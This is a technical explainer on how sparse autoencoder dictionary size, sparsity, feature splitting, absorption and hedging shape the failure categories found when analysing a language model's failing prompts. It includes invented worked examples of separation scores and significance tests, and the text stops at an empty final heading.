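# How dictionary size, feature splitting and feature absorption shape the failure categories found with sparse autoencoders

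## How does a sparse autoencoder turn failing inputs into categories?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers took up the method to study language models, which represent text internally as vectors. The individual numbers in such a vector rarely have a meaning that a person can state, but the directions an SAE learns often do. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives "Arabic text" and citations in scientific papers as early examples.

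An evaluation can produce thousands of prompts that a model got wrong without showing what they have in common. Reading them all is slow, and a checklist of suspected causes misses any that nobody suspected. A sparse autoencoder proposes groups without a checklist. Each direction it learns is active on some inputs and inactive on the rest. If the model fails unusually often on the inputs where a direction is active, those inputs and a short description of them form a failure category. A prompt can belong to several categories at once, whereas ordinary clustering puts each prompt in a single group.

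The categories depend heavily on how many directions the network may learn and how many of them it may use for one input. The analyst chooses both numbers before looking at any failure. Depending on these choices, a single cause of failure can appear as one category, as many narrower categories (feature splitting), or as a category with some of its cases missing (feature absorption).

### The network and its two settings

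A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a vector x of D numbers into M new numbers z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vz + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the numbers in W, V, b and c. Each of the M entries of z is a latent, which fires on an input when its value is above zero. Each latent has its own column of V, which is a direction in the original space, and the M columns together are the dictionary. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore a constant offset b plus the directions of the firing latents, each multiplied by its latent's value in z.

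Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. This loss does not measure failure or meaning. With enough latents and no further constraint, the network could copy its input, and no latent would need to correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparsity constraint prevents this by allowing only a few latents to fire on any one input. The intuition, according to Peng and colleagues, is that a dataset spans many concepts but a single sentence contains very few.

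There are two common ways to enforce sparsity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, added an L1 penalty to the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values, and a larger λ drives more of them to zero. Sparsity is measured by L0, the number of latents above zero, which the L1 penalty controls only indirectly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that the penalty also shrinks every positive value towards zero, including those of latents that should fire strongly. They instead use TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. The analyst then sets the number of firing latents directly, and the loss is just the reconstruction error (in practice with a small extra term to keep latents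 in use). On vectors from OpenAI's GPT models, they found that TopK reconstructed the input more accurately than the L1 version at the same sparsity.

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent fires only if its value is among the k largest for that input. A prompt can therefore have the relevant property but be left out of the category because k other latents have larger values.

The dictionary size M is the number of latents. The sparsity level k is the number of latents that fire on each input, or the average number (L0) if training does not fix it. Together they set the average size of a category, because N inputs give an average of Nk/M inputs per latent. With 10,000 texts, M = 256 and k = 8, each latent fires on about 312 texts on average. Actual sizes vary widely, and some latents are dead, meaning they never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no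 countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents. Dictionary size is therefore an upper limit on the number of categories, and the actual number can be much lower.

### Two kinds of vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of activations for every token. Cunningham and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the activations of small open models. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) comes closer to failure analysis. Its tool, SAEfarer, decomposes the activations of a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Each token has a vector of 768 numbers, the dictionary has 6,144 latents, and eight of them fire per token. Users can rank the latents by the classifier's error rate on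 the articles where each one fires.

The alternative is to use a separate embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a commercial embedding model that returns 1,536 numbers per text. The analyst needs only the failing model's inputs and a record of which ones failed, not access to the model's internals.

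Categories built from embeddings follow the distinctions that the embedding model makes, so a property that causes the studied model to fail but leaves little trace in the embedding will not become a category. Categories built from the studied model's own activations follow that model's distinctions instead. This helps when the model represents a property but handles it badly. It may be a drawback when the model fails because it does not represent the property, since the activations may then contain no trace of it for the autoencoder to decompose.

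Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They feed text from any source through one fixed "reader" model and use the dictionary already trained on that reader. Their categories are token-level, like SAEfarer's, but describe the text as the reader represents it, regardless of which model wrote it or failed on it.

### From tokens to prompts

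Failure is usually a property of a whole prompt, but each token has its own activations, so an analyst who uses them must pool them into one value per prompt. The pooling rules in use can rank the same prompts differently. In the invented example below, a latent fires once, strongly, in a short prompt A and six times, weakly, in a longer prompt B.

| Pooling rule | Prompt A: 10 tokens, one firing of 3.0 | Prompt B: 30 tokens, six firings of 1.0 |
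|---|---|---|
| Any token fires | yes | yes |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean per token | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Kerrigan and colleagues use the first rule, so one firing token is enough to put an article in the category. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum and, for some tasks, convert it to present or absent. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) describes a sum over each token's strongest latents. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that the maximum did consistently but only slightly worse than the sum in document retrieval, probably because it discards repeated weaker firings. None of these studies includes a comparable test on failure categories.

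Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use the mean and do without a yes-or-no boundary. For each latent they compute a weighted average of the model's scores, in which an input counts in proportion to the latent's mean activation on it:

weighted score = Σ (score × mean activation) / Σ (mean activation)

If failures score 0 and successes score 1, one minus this figure is a weighted failure rate. The calculation divides by the number of tokens so that long inputs do not dominate.

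Under the any-token rule, long prompts land in more categories than short ones. With eight latents per token, a 100-token prompt could make as many as 800 different latents fire. If long prompts also fail more often, many latents will show a raised failure rate because of prompt length rather than their apparent subject. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the activations over a span of text before decomposing them into a single sparse code, so the limit of k latents applies to the whole span. Embeddings already represent each text as a single vector, but long texts still make labels hard to write. In their code repository, *HypotheSAEs*, Movva and colleagues recommend either summarising texts of more than about 500 words or cutting them into chunks that inherit the label of the whole. In a failure analysis, chunking would mark every piece of a failed prompt as failed, including pieces that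 had nothing to do with the failure.

### The separation score, with an invented example

Once each prompt is either inside or outside a latent's set, the analyst needs a measure of how strongly membership goes with failure. The separation score is the failure rate inside minus the failure rate outside. Movva and colleagues define it for any target Y. With Y = 1 for a failure and Y = 0 for a success, and Z = 1 when the latent fires, it is

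S = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

where E stands for the average. In their theory they use the absolute value of the difference, and in their results they keep the sign. For failures the sign matters, since a negative score marks inputs that the model handles better than the rest.

In an invented example, a model answers 10,000 prompts and fails on 1,000 of them, a base rate of 10%. 400 of the prompts contain a negated instruction such as "do not use a list", and the model fails on 80 of those. The failure rate is 80/400 = 0.200 for prompts with a negated instruction and 920/9,600 = 0.096 for the rest. The separation score is the difference, 0.200 − 0.096 = 0.104, so the model fails about ten percentage points more often when a prompt contains a negated instruction.

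At the failure rate of the other prompts, these 400 prompts would still produce about 38 failures, so negation might explain only about 42 of the 80. The group's failure rate is double that of the other prompts, but it accounts for only 8% of all failures, so even a genuine category can leave most failures unexplained.

### The HypotheSAEs procedure with failure as the target

Movva and colleagues built HypotheSAEs to find which properties of a text predict an outcome. The outcomes they studied were clicks on news headlines, restaurant star ratings and the party of speakers in the US Congress. The method could also be applied with "the model failed" as the outcome, but their paper does not test this.

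The *HypotheSAEs* repository advises starting with a simple regression from the embeddings to the target, in this case failure, and testing it on held-out texts. If the embeddings do not predict failure at all, the dictionary is unlikely to yield useful categories.

The analyst then trains a TopK dictionary on the prompt embeddings, without failure labels, using a width and sparsity level suited to the dataset. The result is a table of how strongly each latent fires on each prompt, with one row per prompt and one column per latent.

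Next, Movva and colleagues select latents by fitting a regression that predicts the target from all latents at once, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients (Lasso). The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and they adjust it until a chosen number of latents remains, 20 in their experiments on real data. The repository also offers selection by correlation or by a version of the separation score, and the choice affects which failures the analyst sees. In the invented example, a latent that fires on exactly the 400 negated prompts has a separation score of 0.104 and a correlation with failure of 0.068, counting the latent as on or off. Suppose another latent fires on only ten prompts, of which five fail. Its separation score is much higher (0.400), but its correlation is lower (0.042) because it covers so few prompts. Ranking by separation therefore favours small, severe categories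 more than ranking by correlation, which also takes into account how common a category is.

A language model then labels each selected latent. It receives ten texts on which the latent fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and names a concept present in the first group and absent from the second. Movva and colleagues generate three candidate labels per latent. For each candidate, a second model marks which of 200 further texts contain the concept, and they keep the label whose marks best match the latent's activations.

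The label is a weak point because it can describe its latent poorly. In one experiment on restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues wrote ten labels for each of 20 latents and compared the best-fitting set with the worst-fitting set. On held-out reviews, the best labels together explained 76% of the variance in star ratings and the worst explained 61%, although both sets described the same latents. Labels can also be too narrow. One latent fired on European leaders generally, but its label was about Napoleon because its strongest examples were. An analyst who relied on such a label for a failure category would investigate a narrower problem than the one the latent detected.

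Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far a label's separation score can differ from that of its latent. The difference is at most

δ = (1 − a) / q

Here a measures how well the latent and its labelled concept agree in both directions. It is the smaller of two shares, the share of texts firing the latent that contain the concept and the share of texts containing the concept that fire the latent. The denominator q is the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share of texts on which the latent does not fire.

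For failure analysis, this limit can be too loose to reassure. For example, if the label for the latent that fires on exactly the 400 negated prompts also fits 400 prompts, 360 of them the same, then a = 0.9, q = 0.96 and δ = 0.104, which is as large as the separation score itself. The worst case is possible, because if the 40 prompts lost were all failures and the 40 gained were all successes, the labelled group would have 40 failures in 400, exactly the base rate. If the mismatched prompts were instead typical of the groups they came from, the score would fall only to about 0.093. So 90% agreement may be good enough, but to find out, the analyst has to measure the failure rate among the prompts the label fits.

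In the last step, a language model reads prompts that played no part in training or selection and marks which fit the label. The analyst computes the separation score from these marks and the recorded failures, without using the latent again. Peng and colleagues think this step answers an important objection to sparse autoencoders. Two large evaluations, one of them across 113 classification tasks, found that latents were worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept specified in advance. Peng and colleagues accept those results but argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody had specified. An unreliable latent can still point to a real pattern, which direct annotation can then confirm or reject. The argument fits failure analysis well, but annotation only corrects the membership of categories the analyst has already found, so it cannot recover a cause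 for which no latent was selected.

Movva and colleagues proposed 20 labels for each of the three real datasets and tested them on held-out texts. They counted a label as significant only if it still predicted the target in a regression that included the other 19, after correcting for multiple tests. Their method produced 45 significant labels out of 60, while three rival methods produced 24, 23 and 20. The test penalises redundant labels, so this result is evidence that the method finds distinct patterns. The targets were quite different from model failures, so the method may not do as well on those.

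Their experiments on Wikipedia articles resemble a failure analysis more closely. They marked an article as positive if it belonged to any of five known topics, much as a prompt may fail for any of several unrelated reasons, and checked whether the method recovered the five topics. It recovered two exactly. The other three labels were related to the right topic but were too narrow or too broad. One described New York State highways when the true topic was roads across the north-eastern United States, and another described historical battles in general when the topic covered only those since 1800. This was also an easier problem than most failure analyses because every article in one of the five topics counted as positive, whereas in the invented example, four out of five prompts with a negated instruction succeed.

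## What changes when the dictionary gets wider?

A label that is narrower or broader than the true topic, as some were for the Wikipedia articles, may still describe its latent accurately, because the latent itself may be too narrow or too broad. A latent's breadth depends partly on the width of the dictionary. The documentation for *HypotheSAEs* illustrates this with restaurant reviews. A dictionary with 16 latents, four of which fire per review, might learn one latent for any mention of price. With 32 latents and four still firing per review, it might learn separate latents for high and low prices. When several more specific latents replace a broad one like this, it is called feature splitting.

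Splitting a feature helps when the model's failure rate differs between the parts. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews that mention price, half mention low prices and half mention high prices, and a model misreads 30% of the low-price reviews and 10% of the high-price ones. A narrow dictionary gives one "price" category with a 20% failure rate, which hides that low-price reviews account for most of the errors. If the model misreads 20% of both kinds, "price" is the right category, and a wider dictionary lists the same problem twice. Dictionary training doesn't take the model's failures into account, so it can't determine which width is better.

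### How researchers first described splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on the activations of a one-layer language model. In the dictionary with 512 latents, for example, one latent seemed to fire on all base64 text, which is binary data written as ordinary letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

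Two of the three latents were easy to describe, since one preferred letters and the other digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encoded readable text, a distinction nobody had been looking for. The division between letters and digits is probably less interesting. The model's tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so after a token made of digits, the model can predict that the next one will not be a digit. A split can therefore follow a distinction that helps the model predict text but means little to a person investigating failures.

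Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematical and scientific writing across the three widths and found that some split while others merged. An analyst who finds a narrow category therefore cannot always trace it back to a single broader one.

"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an ideal set of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary summarizes that set. If so, the exact number of latents matters less than it first appears, because every width describes the same underlying features in more or less detail.

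### Why training favours splitting

Extra latents can lower the training loss in two ways. A more specific direction can match its inputs more closely, which reduces the reconstruction error. A specific latent can also activate in place of two general ones, which makes the representation sparser.

Suppose an input contains two features with perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, so the L1 penalty applies to a total of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same input with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. If the dictionary has a latent to spare, using it for the combination lowers the penalty. A TopK dictionary has no L1 penalty, but merging the features still frees one of the k active latents to represent something else.

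Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, extends this argument to the extreme case, where a wide enough dictionary with an L1 penalty has an optimal solution with one latent for every datapoint. A failure analysis built on that solution would have one category per prompt and would explain nothing. Fewer latents suffice if many datapoints lie along the same lines from the offset b, or if the penalty is strong enough that points near b need no latent. The result describes an ideal solution rather than what training reaches in practice, but it gives no reason to expect splitting to stop at the level of detail a person would choose.

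Dorrell also shows why broad latents are vulnerable. Since every labrador is a dog, a "labrador" latent would fire only when a "dog" latent was also firing. Under the L1 objective, an optimal dictionary cannot contain such a pair unless the two directions are identical. A set of latents that never fire together, such as one for each breed, is stable. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a dictionary trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found none that broke the condition. Because the training objective would produce splitting anyway, splitting is weak evidence about how the language model organises its concepts.

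A lower loss does not show that the new latents are better categories. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a distribution on which a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary of two latents. Extra width also does not always produce more usable latents. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, compared expansion factors (the number of latents divided by the length of the vector) of 8, 16 and 32. The smallest dictionaries had broad latents that mixed concepts, while the largest had fragmented concepts and many dead latents. A factor of 16 worked best on those images, but this may not carry over to text.

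### New information and restated information

A wider dictionary also learns concepts that the narrower one missed. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask developed a way to separate these new concepts from splits. They used eight dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

They compare the direction of each latent in the wider dictionary with every direction in the narrower one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the closest match is above 0.7, they call the latent a reconstruction latent, because it repeats something the narrower dictionary already represents. Otherwise they call it a novel latent.

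To check the sorting, they insert one latent at a time into the narrower dictionary and measure the reconstruction error. A latent with new information should lower the error. A latent that repeats old information should raise it, because the dictionary now counts the same thing twice. For the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, they found:

| Type of latent in the wider dictionary | Number | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
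|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

In this pair, 43% of the wider dictionary's latents were novel and 57% were reconstruction latents, compared with Bussmann and Leask's headline figures of about 35% and 65%. The novel latents behaved more consistently, with 96% lowering the error, but almost a third of the reconstruction latents lowered it too. The proportions also depend on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary.

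One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the narrower dictionary fired on words such as "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of only 0.35. A single latent for weekdays in the 768-latent dictionary had split into separate latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent dictionary. If a model mishandled prompts containing "make sure", the narrowest dictionary would have no suitable category. It would have one for failures on prompts about Mondays, but the other weekdays would dilute that category's failure rate.

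Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) extended the experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by adding all the novel latents to a narrow dictionary, then swapping groups of its old latents for the corresponding reconstruction latents. They repeated this to move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents increased the number of latents that fired per token, while swapping reduced it on average, as expected if reconstruction latents mainly represent existing information more sparsely. They obtained a similar result with two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 model, but had to lower the threshold to 0.4. Between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so differences between training runs explain little of the 43%.

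A wider dictionary both adds new features and splits existing ones, so there may be no single width that suits every failure. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post notes that a dictionary of any width may split some features too finely while still missing rare ones.

### Latents made of other latents

Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary, which suggests that they combine existing latents rather than split one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can describe any coloured shape with six latents, two of which fire at a time. A wider one can learn nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square only needs the "blue square" latent to fire. The representation is sparser, but "blue" and "square" no longer have their own latents.

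To find out how common such combinations are, they trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of the first, a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE represents each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The parts of a latent that fired on Albert Einstein included science and scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a latent for the Android operating system were mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

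Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% for guessing. The four wrong candidates were random latents, so the test shows that the parts are informative but not that they define the latent precisely. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may miss some of the content. Stronger evidence is that the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest ordinary counterpart and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

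Combined latents can make a failure analysis misleadingly specific. If a model does badly on questions about German scientists, an analysis with a wide dictionary might list Einstein, Planck and Heisenberg as three separate categories. An analyst could decompose the three latents to look for a shared part, although neither study tried this on failures.

### When the dictionary is too narrow

A narrow dictionary avoids some splitting, but its categories can be impure as well as incomplete. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that when there are too few latents for two correlated features, one latent tends to mix them. They call this feature hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction loss, because squared error is lower when the latent approximates both features than when it represents one perfectly.

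The effect appears even in a dictionary with a single latent. In one of their examples, a parent feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with its child on another 10%. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it reconstructs the first group perfectly and leaves an error of 1 on the second, for an average loss of 0.10. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards the child makes it impure, but the errors become 0.084 and 0.445, and the average loss falls to 0.3 × 0.084 + 0.1 × 0.445 ≈ 0.070. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent this in this case, because the child never occurs without the parent and adding its direction does not make the latent fire more often.

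This can also happen between features that are not parent and child. When two features tended to occur together, Chanin and colleagues found mixing under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent for one acquired a negative component of the other. They found no mixing when the two features were independent.

To measure hedging in real language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, each should now lose its share of the features that the new latents represent. The researchers measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, beyond the movement expected by chance. On Gemma 2, hedging was much more severe in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew, but it had not reached zero at 65,536 latents,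 the widest they tested. In a separate case study, they added one latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction represented an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

Hedging could lead an analyst to blame a failure on the wrong property. Suppose requests for code often also specify an exact output format, and the model fails because of the format. A latent for code requests that contains some of the format feature will fire most strongly when both are present. Its label may name either property, and if the label is "requests for code", the analyst will look for a problem with code. This is an inference from how hedging works, since Chanin and colleagues did not study failures.

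Mixed latents also occur in dictionaries trained on text embeddings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a latent that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise in a dictionary of 4,096 latents. These topics had separate latents in a dictionary of 131,072. A failure rate for the mixed latent would average over three groups of prompts that share little beyond a word.

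Narrowing the dictionary to prevent splitting therefore increases hedging, while widening it increases splitting and, according to Chanin and colleagues, absorption. Nested dictionaries, which hold several widths at once, shift the balance between these problems without removing them.

### Is there a correct granularity?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They argue that sparse autoencoders do not provide such a set. Narrow dictionaries are incomplete because wider ones contain novel latents. The latents of wide dictionaries are often not atomic because meta-SAEs can decompose them. When they tested how well the best single latent at each width could detect known properties in eight datasets, the most accurate width varied by dataset. They advise trying several widths and choosing the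 one that suits the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist and whether another method could find them.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg think that such units may exist and that sparse autoencoders can find them. They start from the assumption that a representation is an exact sum of a few features from a fixed set, which they call atoms. If the inputs cover the possible combinations richly enough, they prove that any smaller dictionary giving an exact description must use at least twice as many features on some input. Real dictionaries are too small to include every atom, but the theory predicts that they recover the most common ones first. An atom that occurs on a share p of inputs is recovered if

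p ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant that the theory does not specify. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms qualify. Dictionaries of different widths should then differ mainly in how far down the list they reach.

The researchers tested this with two large embedding models and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match, again with a similarity of at least 0.7, in every wider dictionary. This is compatible with the stitching results because the two percentages have different denominators. Peng and colleagues measure how much of a narrow dictionary survives widening, whereas Bussmann and Leask measure how much of a wide dictionary was already in a narrower one. Roughly 2,900 surviving directions are most of a 4,096-latent dictionary but only about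 2% of one with 131,072, so a wider dictionary can keep a stable core and still add many new latents.

The theory also predicts how splitting depends on dictionary size. If a dictionary has room for only one latent for pets, dogs and cats, that latent will fire on all pets. With room for two, training favours "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on every pet. With room for three, the broad latent can return beside the two narrow ones. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for inputs beginning with the letter "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the broad "a" latent's recall, the share of those inputs on which it fired.

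| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most of the missing cases. The widest dictionary had both the broad latent and the separate ones. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the narrower dictionaries as many active latents per input as the widest one, so the tight sparsity may have caused the split more than the width did.

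Dorrell's analysis, in which a parent and child cannot coexist, appears to rule out this recovery. The two theories penalize firing latents differently. Under an L1 penalty, any merger that reduces total activation lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues instead let a fixed number of latents fire on each input without penalty, so once that number is large enough, merging a parent with its child has no advantage. Their theory also requires the directions to stay well apart, which excludes a dictionary with one latent for every text.

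But a looser sparsity setting does not always prevent splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment on a small network trained on three artificial tasks, where the number of meaningful features has a known limit. With a moderate L1 penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a very weak penalty it kept rising, and with a very strong one the features vanished. These results do not contradict the test on prefixes, because this experiment counted features, while that test checked whether a broad latent survived. Width alone is therefore not enough to judge a dictionary's granularity.

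If Leask and colleagues are right, an analyst who finds twelve failure categories should not conclude that the model has twelve weaknesses. The analyst can still establish that prompts fitting a description fail unusually often. Under the atomic theory, the analyst could also claim that a category matches a stable unit of the representation if it reappears across dictionary widths. To support that claim, the analyst should compare the prompts the latents fire on as well as their directions. The broad "a" latent at width 2,048 still pointed almost entirely along the "a" direction, yet it did not fire on 76% of the inputs beginning with "ab".

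Even a latent that reappears at every width may not represent a cause of failure, since it may correlate with failure only because of prompt length. A cause such as "a negated instruction in a long prompt" could combine several atoms and match none of them individually. Rare causes are even harder to identify. The theory predicts that dictionaries recover common atoms first, so a category that appears only at the greatest width may be a fragment or a real but rare problem. So far the evidence for atoms comes from two embedding models, and neither side of the dispute has tested its claims on failure categories.

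## What happens to the evidence when one failure cause is split across many latents?

When a failure cause is split across many latents, each latent has the same failure rate as the whole cause but fires on far fewer prompts, so its link to failure is harder to distinguish from coincidence.

In the invented example, 400 of 10,000 prompts contain a negated instruction, and the model fails on 80 of those 400. Suppose a wider dictionary has eight narrow latents instead of one general latent for negated instructions, such as one for "do not use a list" and another for "never mention prices". Each fires on 50 of the 400 prompts, the model fails on 10 of those 50, and no two latents fire on the same prompt.

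### The same failure rate with weaker evidence

The failure rate inside each fragment is 10/50 = 0.200, the same as for the whole category. The rate outside rises slightly, from 0.096 to 990/9,950 = 0.0995, because the other seven fragments now count as outside. The separation score therefore falls only slightly, from 0.104 to 0.101.

To judge whether chance could produce such a score, an analyst can divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

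z = S / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/(N − n)) )

Here S is the separation score, p is the overall failure rate, n is the number of prompts in the category and N is the total number of prompts. When n is much smaller than N, the 1/n term dominates, so splitting a category into m equal parts divides z by roughly √m. The p-value is the probability of a z at least as far from zero as the observed one if category membership were unrelated to failure.

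| Latents sharing the cause | Prompts each | Failures each | Separation score | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 0.104 | 6.8 | below 0.000001 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 0.102 | 4.8 | 0.000002 |
| 4 | 100 | 20 | 0.101 | 3.4 | 0.0008 |
| 8 | 50 | 10 | 0.101 | 2.4 | 0.018 |

Movva and colleagues test 20 hypotheses at a time and require a p-value below 0.0025, which is the usual limit of 0.05 divided by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). Each fragment would pass if the failure cause were split across four latents, but not if it were split across eight. In a dictionary with 1,024 latents unrelated to failure, about 18 would have a p-value of 0.018 or less by chance. That estimate is too low for groups this small. An exact calculation gives a 2.5% chance of ten or more failures among 50 randomly chosen prompts, so about 25 of 1,024 unrelated latents of this size would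 do at least as well as one of the eight real fragments.

The number of failures would also vary around ten in real fragments. A fragment with a true failure rate of 20% has about a 29% chance of reaching the 12 failures needed to pass the threshold. The analyst would typically find two of the eight fragments, both with observed failure rates of at least 24%, and would report them as two narrow problems with overstated failure rates.

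The evidence gets weaker when the analyst sets prompts aside for testing. With 2,000 held-out prompts, the held-out size Movva and colleagues used for their Wikipedia articles, the unsplit category would have about 80 prompts and a z of 3.0, which only just passes. A fragment would have ten prompts and a z of 1.1.

Collecting more prompts restores the evidence. With twice as many prompts in the same proportions, each fragment would have a z of 3.3, but the analyst might then report eight weaknesses where there is one. The regression that Movva and colleagues use to penalise redundant labels would not prevent this, because fragments that never overlap account for different failures and so are not redundant.

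A broad label can undo the split, whereas a narrow one such as "asks for no bullet points" preserves it. If the labelling model describes one fragment as "contains a negated instruction", the annotation step will mark all 400 prompts and recover the full category. If several fragments get that label, their annotations will be nearly identical, and the regression will show that they are redundant.

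### Which latents reach the test?

Analysts rarely test every latent, so the selection rule determines which fragments get labeled. The table compares the unsplit latent and one of its fragments with the small latent from the earlier example, which fires on ten prompts, five of them failures. The last column gives each latent's covariance with failure, which is the correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations. Lasso admits latents in order of covariance as the penalty falls, provided they are either on or off, rarely fire together and enter the regression without rescaling.

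| Latent | Separation score | Correlation | Covariance (order of entry for Lasso) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated instructions, unsplit | 0.104 | 0.068 | 0.0040 |
| One of eight fragments | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.0005 |
| Ten prompts, five failures | 0.400 | 0.042 | 0.0004 |

When latents are ranked by correlation, the unsplit latent comes above the small latent but its fragments come below it, so splitting can reverse the apparent importance of two problems. The separation score barely changes after the split, but it ranks the small latent far ahead with or without splitting. Lasso still ranks the fragments slightly above the small latent, but real activations vary in strength, which could easily change that order.

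The separation rule in the *HypotheSAEs* code has another source of noise. It compares the N prompts on which a latent fires most strongly with prompts on which it does not fire, and the documentation's example uses 100 of each. With samples that small, the standard error of the score is about 0.042, so about 14 of 1,024 unrelated latents would score at least 0.104 in either direction by chance. The documentation also lists correlation as the default rule in one place and separation in another, so setting the rule explicitly is safer.

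Lasso handles overlapping latents well: if two latents fire on the same prompts, one tends to get a coefficient of zero because the other can explain the same failures. But if a failure cause is split across eight latents that never fire on the same prompts, none can replace another, so Lasso will not reduce them to one. If the limit on the number of latents falls among these eight and they are nearly tied, small chance differences in the data determine which are kept. Adding latents from a narrower dictionary to the regression would let Lasso select a broad latent instead, if one exists.

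If a list is limited to 20 hypotheses, eight surviving fragments of one cause leave only 12 places for everything else. This redundancy can hide a finding. Movva and colleagues tested BERTopic, a rival method that clusters text embeddings, by allowing it five hypotheses for five known Wikipedia topics. It produced redundant hypotheses about state highways and missed battles entirely.

Their results for restaurant reviews contain a milder example. Of the 15 labels that significantly predicted star ratings, six concerned staff or service, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff". All six stayed significant in the same regression, so each added some information about ratings, but a restaurant owner might still regard them as one problem. The latents may be fragments of a broader latent, or they may track different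 degrees of complaint. We can't tell which from the labels alone.

Testing more hypotheses yields more significant labels, but with diminishing returns. On speeches from the US Congress, Movva and colleagues found 15 significant labels when they tested 20 and 33 when they tested 100. Testing more hypotheses also makes the Bonferroni threshold stricter. At 100 hypotheses the threshold would be 0.0005, and a cause split into four fragments that each pass at 20 hypotheses would fail.

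### Correcting for a thousand latents

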